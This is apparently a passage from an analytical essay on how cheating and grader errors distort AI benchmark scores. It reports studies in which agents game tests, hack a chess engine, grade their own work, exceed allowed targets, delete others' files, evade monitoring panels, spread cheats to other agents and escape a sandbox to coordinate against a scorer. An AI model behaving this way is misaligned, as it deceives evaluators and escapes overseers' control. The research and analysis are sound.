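Unsolvable tasks add to the loss near the top of the scale. They cost a weak agent little, because it would have failed most of those tasks even if they had been sound. The table uses the same error rates and assumes that no agent passes an unsolvable task:

| Share of solvable tasks solved | Score if all tasks are solvable | Score if 10% are unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
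| 20% | 26% | 23.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 74% | 66.6% |
| 100% | 90% | 81% |

With the unsolvable tasks included, the score matches the agent's success rate on solvable tasks when that rate is about 32%, instead of 50%. An agent that solves every solvable task scores 81%, so a reader could easily think it still had a fifth of the tasks to learn. Real agents do pass some broken tasks, which is how the best score on SWE-Bench Pro exceeded the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit.

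All this applies to a single benchmark as agents improve on it. When scores get high, developers tend to bring in harder tasks, and the solve rate drops again. With fixed error rates, the same model could then have an understated score on the old benchmark and an overstated one on the new. Even a strong model can have a low solve rate: GPT-6 Astra, for example, passed only 14.9% of its runs on *FrontierPhysics*. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic whether today's scores are mostly too high or too low.

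### How much more lenient would grading have to become?

The shift toward understatement depends on f and m staying fixed. A large enough rise in f would offset it. To have a net error of E at a given solve rate, an agent needs:

f = (E + sm)/(1 − s)

In the example, the agent that solved 80% of its tasks left only 20% that could become false passes. For its errors to cancel, f would have to rise from 10% to 40%, so a modest increase in cheating wouldn't be enough. For its score to be 6 points too high, like the weaker agent's, f would have to reach 70%.

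But f can rise a lot without any change in an agent's behavior. Suppose an agent cheats successfully in a random 30% of its runs and works honestly in the rest, and the grader makes no other mistakes. Any run that used forbidden help counts as unsolved.

| Honest ability | Score | Strict solve rate | f | Score minus honest ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 14% | 35% | 24 points |
| 80% | 86% | 56% | 68% | 6 points |

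By the strict standard, both scores are 30 points too high. Compared with what the agents could do honestly, the weaker agent's score is 24 points too high and the stronger agent's is 6 points too high, because the stronger agent could have solved most of the tasks it cheated on. So if the rate of cheating stays the same, cheating exaggerates ability less as agents improve.

If an agent instead cheats only when it is stuck, and gets away with it on 30% of the tasks it can't solve, f stays at 30% however good the agent becomes, and the overstatement again falls from 24 points to 6. The cheated share also shrinks, since a better agent is stuck less often. But agents cheat even on tasks they could solve. In the Dreadnode study, they solved many more puzzles cleanly once the instructions forbade cheating.

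### Experiments with planted shortcuts

*BAITBENCH* uses three machine-learning tasks to test how often agents take a shortcut when they find one, which the arithmetic doesn't show. In each task, an agent trains a program to predict numbers or labels and tries to get the best score on a public test set. The final program then also runs on hidden data where the shortcut doesn't work.

In the first task, each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the same entities appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can learn the general relationship between the features and the target, or it can look up an entity's past values and average them. The look-up gives a better public score but fails on new entities. The second task hides near-copies of the test rows in the training data. The third uses random binary labels, each value equally likely, so an agent can't reliably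 beat 50% accuracy without cheating.

Seven agents each attempted 180 versions of these tasks. On average, the two judge models classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. A third judge, from a model family with no agent in the study, classified 59.5% as reward hacking.

The results don't show that the stronger model in a family cheats more. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 76.1% of runs and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 69.4%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 62.2% and Gemini 3 Flash in 65.3%. Both differences are within the margin of error. Moving GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to a shared scaffold didn't significantly change their cheating rates.

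The task mattered more. Agents cheated in 82.5% of runs on the entity task, 72.5% on the near-copies and 16.3% on the coin flips. The coin-flip figure depends partly on the judging rule, which allowed agents to read the test labels as long as the final program didn't exploit them.

Cheating also fell as the amount of data grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. The researchers think more data makes the real relationship in the data easier to find. If so, a stronger agent might also cheat less, since it finds honest work easier. But the pattern didn't hold on the entity task, where looking up the answer may have remained the easiest way to get a high score.

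In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the task had an even larger effect. They gave 17 models one attempt at each of 38 research tasks, with instructions that neither invited nor forbade cheating. In 18 tasks, the agent had to build something specific, such as fast code. The other 20 covered more of the research process, and the agent could make claims that left little trace in its code.

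The models cheated in 30.5% of open-ended attempts and 2.9% of specific ones. All 17 cheated on at least three tasks. One open-ended task asked the agent to certify a model, and every agent that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Huang and colleagues found that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model did.

That matters for the trend because developers may give stronger agents longer and more open-ended tasks. If future benchmarks look more like the open-ended group, f could rise even if models become no more likely to cheat on a given task. This is plausible, but testing it would require running the same models on old and new benchmarks.

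Huang and colleagues could identify when cheating began in 51 runs, and the median starting point was 71% of the way through the run. Some of these agents may have turned to cheating after honest attempts failed, which would fit the idea that better agents have less reason to cheat. Or the opportunity to cheat may have come late, when the agent started to evaluate its work.

### Tasks that can only be passed by cheating

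If a benchmark allows no honest pass, s is zero and the pass rate equals f. *ImpossibleBench*, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this design to coding. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent that passes must have exploited the tests. Such a benchmark can measure the tendency to cheat cleanly, but it can't measure m because there are no solved runs for the grader to reject.

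*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine they had no realistic chance of beating. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88% and never won normally. The 36% includes any failed attempts, so successful hacking probably increased even more.

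By June 2025, METR had also seen similar behaviour in o3, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes it as not limited to one model or developer. It would have been reasonable then to expect f to keep rising as models got better at finding exploits.

A task can also be unsolvable by accident, as when AISI misconfigured a hacking task. The model it was testing kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but it shows that a broken task can give a model a reason to cheat. If the cheating succeeds, the task raises the model's score instead of lowering it.

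### Newer models against older ones

The newest measurements don't show a steady rise in cheating. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete what the company calls ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

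Some comparisons within a developer's own models point the same way. They use different tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable:

| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Unwinnable chess | o1-preview, 36% (attempts) | o3, 88% |
| AISI's hacking tasks | GPT-5.4, 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.6% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Claude Opus 5, 14.1% | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1% |
| Gray Swan's scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | Gemini 4 models, 8.0% to 19.5% |

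The Opus comparison is the most direct of the recent ones because it involves two versions of the same product, while the Gemini comparison mixes models of different sizes. The interval around Opus 5.5's rate is wide, at 1.2% to 7.8%, but the older model's rate is well above that range. Rates also vary within the new generation. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon within a week of each other, but Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%.

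The AISI row shows little change. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rate for GPT-5.5, the model in between, as 11.4%. Each figure comes from 475 runs, so differences of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance. AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating across developers. It thinks that how a developer trains a model, including alignment training, substantially affects cheating.

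That explanation fits Gray Swan's results fairly well. The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Grok 4.7, from xAI, cheated in 50.9% of runs. The ranking therefore doesn't separate the effect of a model's strength from that of its developer. Showing that stronger models generally cheat less would require evidence from more model families, with several generations of each.

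The decline hasn't been smooth at OpenAI either. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold, although the model looked unremarkable on AISI's tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked out-of-bounds targets in simulated tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Such attacks aren't the same as false passes, but they make it hard to argue that each OpenAI model up to GPT-6.2 was better behaved than the one before.

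### Why these rates can't be subtracted from scores

A cheating rate of 57.1% on *BAITBENCH* doesn't mean that other benchmark scores are 57 points too high. Every one of its tasks contains a shortcut or offers a way to overfit the public test. If o is the share of a benchmark's tasks with a usable shortcut, and t is how often an agent successfully takes one when it can, then:

false passes from shortcuts = o × t

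If t is 57%, meaning that 57% of runs on tasks with shortcuts end in false passes, a benchmark with shortcuts in 5% of its tasks would have false passes in just under 3% of all runs. If the agent could have solved three quarters of the falsely passed tasks without the shortcut, the score would overstate its ability by only about 0.7 percentage points. With the same t, a benchmark with a shortcut in every task would have false passes in 57% of runs.

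The studies also count different things. *BAITBENCH* has no pass mark, so its rate can't be f. Gray Swan counts agents that cross a boundary while working. Faisal describes one that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but whether it would inflate a benchmark score depends on what the grader checks.

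A low rate can also be misleading, because a model may avoid the kinds of cheating that Gray Swan tests and still copy a published fix on a coding benchmark. Luo and colleagues found, for example, that GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on a far larger share of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro than in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Since a model's cheating rate varies between benchmarks, the useful figure for the net error would be the share of cheated passes on the benchmark in question.

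### Do stronger agents fail unfairly more often?

There is much less evidence on how m changes, but there are good reasons to think it could rise or fall. A stronger agent may find a valid solution that the grader's author never considered, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it found a loophole in an airline's policy. But it may also be better at guessing or remembering what the grader checks for. GPT-5.2 passed a SWE-bench Verified task by recalling a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly require.

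The best available comparison comes from Cui and colleagues' results on OSWorld-Verified for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Dividing the points each agent lost by its solve rate gives m, on the assumption that the grading scripts passed no bad work:

| Agent | Score | Estimated solve rate | Points lost | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.9% | about 66% | about 10 | about 15% |
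| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 22.4% | 28% to 30% | 6 to 8 | 21% to 26% |

The stronger agent lost more points even though the grader rejected a smaller share of its correct work, because it produced more correct work. A score can therefore become increasingly too low even as m falls, if the solve rate rises fast enough. This comparison covers only two agents and relies on indirect estimates of their solve rates, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't establish a trend.

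The expert labels for web agents don't establish that m, the share of correct work that graders reject, rises with model strength. They imply that graders rejected at least 48% of GPT-4o's correct work, 38% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 12% of that of Qwen2.5-VL, the weakest of the three. But these are minimum values, because false passes could be hiding further rejections, and Qwen's true m may have been as high as the others'.

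Audits of a strong model's failures are easy to misread, because a benchmark with a much smaller share of false failures can still have a higher m, the share of correct solutions scored as failures. On CORE-Bench, corrections turned seven of the ten failures by Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code into passes, bringing its total to 42. If all 42 were earned, m was about 17%. On *FrontierPhysics*, only 9 of GPT-6 Astra's 143 failures were false, but it had just 25 recorded passes, so m was about 26% if all of those were earned.

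These two figures come from different models on different benchmarks, so they don't show a trend either. To measure one, researchers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have people judge all the runs, including the passes. If m stays roughly constant, it follows arithmetically that stronger models lose more points to strict graders. Without such a study, though, we can only guess whether m rises or falls as models grow stronger.

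### METR's two ways of counting cheated runs

How evaluators treat cheating can matter more than any difference between models. An example is the time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases this measure on over a hundred varied software tasks.

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours under its standard rule, which counts cheated runs as failures, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower one, or more than four doublings. The 95% interval around the lower estimate is 5 to 40 hours, so the counting rule changed the estimate by far more than the statistical uncertainty under the standard rule.

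It also changes how the model compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Time horizons are especially sensitive to this choice because they convert success rates into task lengths. Suppose an agent honestly completes 35% of the longest tasks in a test and cheats on another 25%. If the cheated runs count as failures, its success rate falls below 50% within the test's range of task lengths. If they count as successes, it passes 60% of even the longest tasks, so the 50% point lies beyond that range. A 25-point change in the success rate on the longest tasks therefore produces a very large change in the estimated time horizon. METR considers results as high as 270 hours to be well outside the range its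 tasks can measure reliably.

Neither count measures what the model can do without cheating, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Dropping the cheated runs didn't help much, because it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research.

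Weaker models have shown a smaller version of the problem. According to gentic.news, GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 5.7 hours when METR counted manipulated runs as failures, and a higher one when it counted them as successes. If the 5.7-hour figure is right, the strict estimate about doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the models improved, but the size of the improvement depends on how METR counts manipulated runs.

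METR published its latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Errors may be growing in both directions, or the tests may be running out of long enough tasks, so harder measurement doesn't necessarily mean that scores are becoming more inflated.

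### Hidden cheating and shared shortcuts

If agents are caught cheating less often, they may be cheating less or hiding it better. METR raised this concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It took the model's fairly open misbehaviour as a sign that OpenAI could catch more serious problems, and warned that if later models visibly misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection.

Huang and colleagues tested how well models can cheat undetected when told to. In one experiment, they allowed agents to cheat on tasks with thresholds that honest baselines hadn't reached. A panel of language models, which was given only the submitted code and the reported score, missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks, or 6.5%. In another experiment, agents had up to five attempts to get a hack past the panel. The number of model-and-task pairs with a successful attempt rose from 7 after the first round to 56 after the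 fifth.

Feedback from the reviewers seems to have helped agents evade them. Among 79 pairs tested both ways, the agent eventually evaded the panel in 40.5% of cases when it received the reviewers' decision and reasons along with its previous attempts, and in 20.3% when it received only a generic rejection. The experiment shows that an audit could record a falling f while the true f stayed the same. It doesn't show that models evade review in ordinary benchmark runs, because these agents had explicit orders to do so.

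Some older ways of detecting cheating may also work less well on stronger models. In 2025, METR looked for suspicious runs by inspecting unusually high scores. If models start to reach those scores without cheating, the runs where they did cheat will no longer stand out.

Agents that work in groups create another uncertainty. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

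The effect persisted when agents moved to a different problem and started with an empty record. The cheating rate was 70% for those previously exposed to an accepted cheat and 32% for those whose first record had also been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The setting alone changed the cheating rate by more than most of the differences between model generations in Gray Swan's results.

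Most benchmark runs are supposed to be isolated, so these rates don't apply to them directly, but isolation can fail. Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the scorer. If one agent in such a group finds a working shortcut, the shortcut can spread to many runs at once. A grader's f could then jump between two tests even though neither the model nor the grader had changed.
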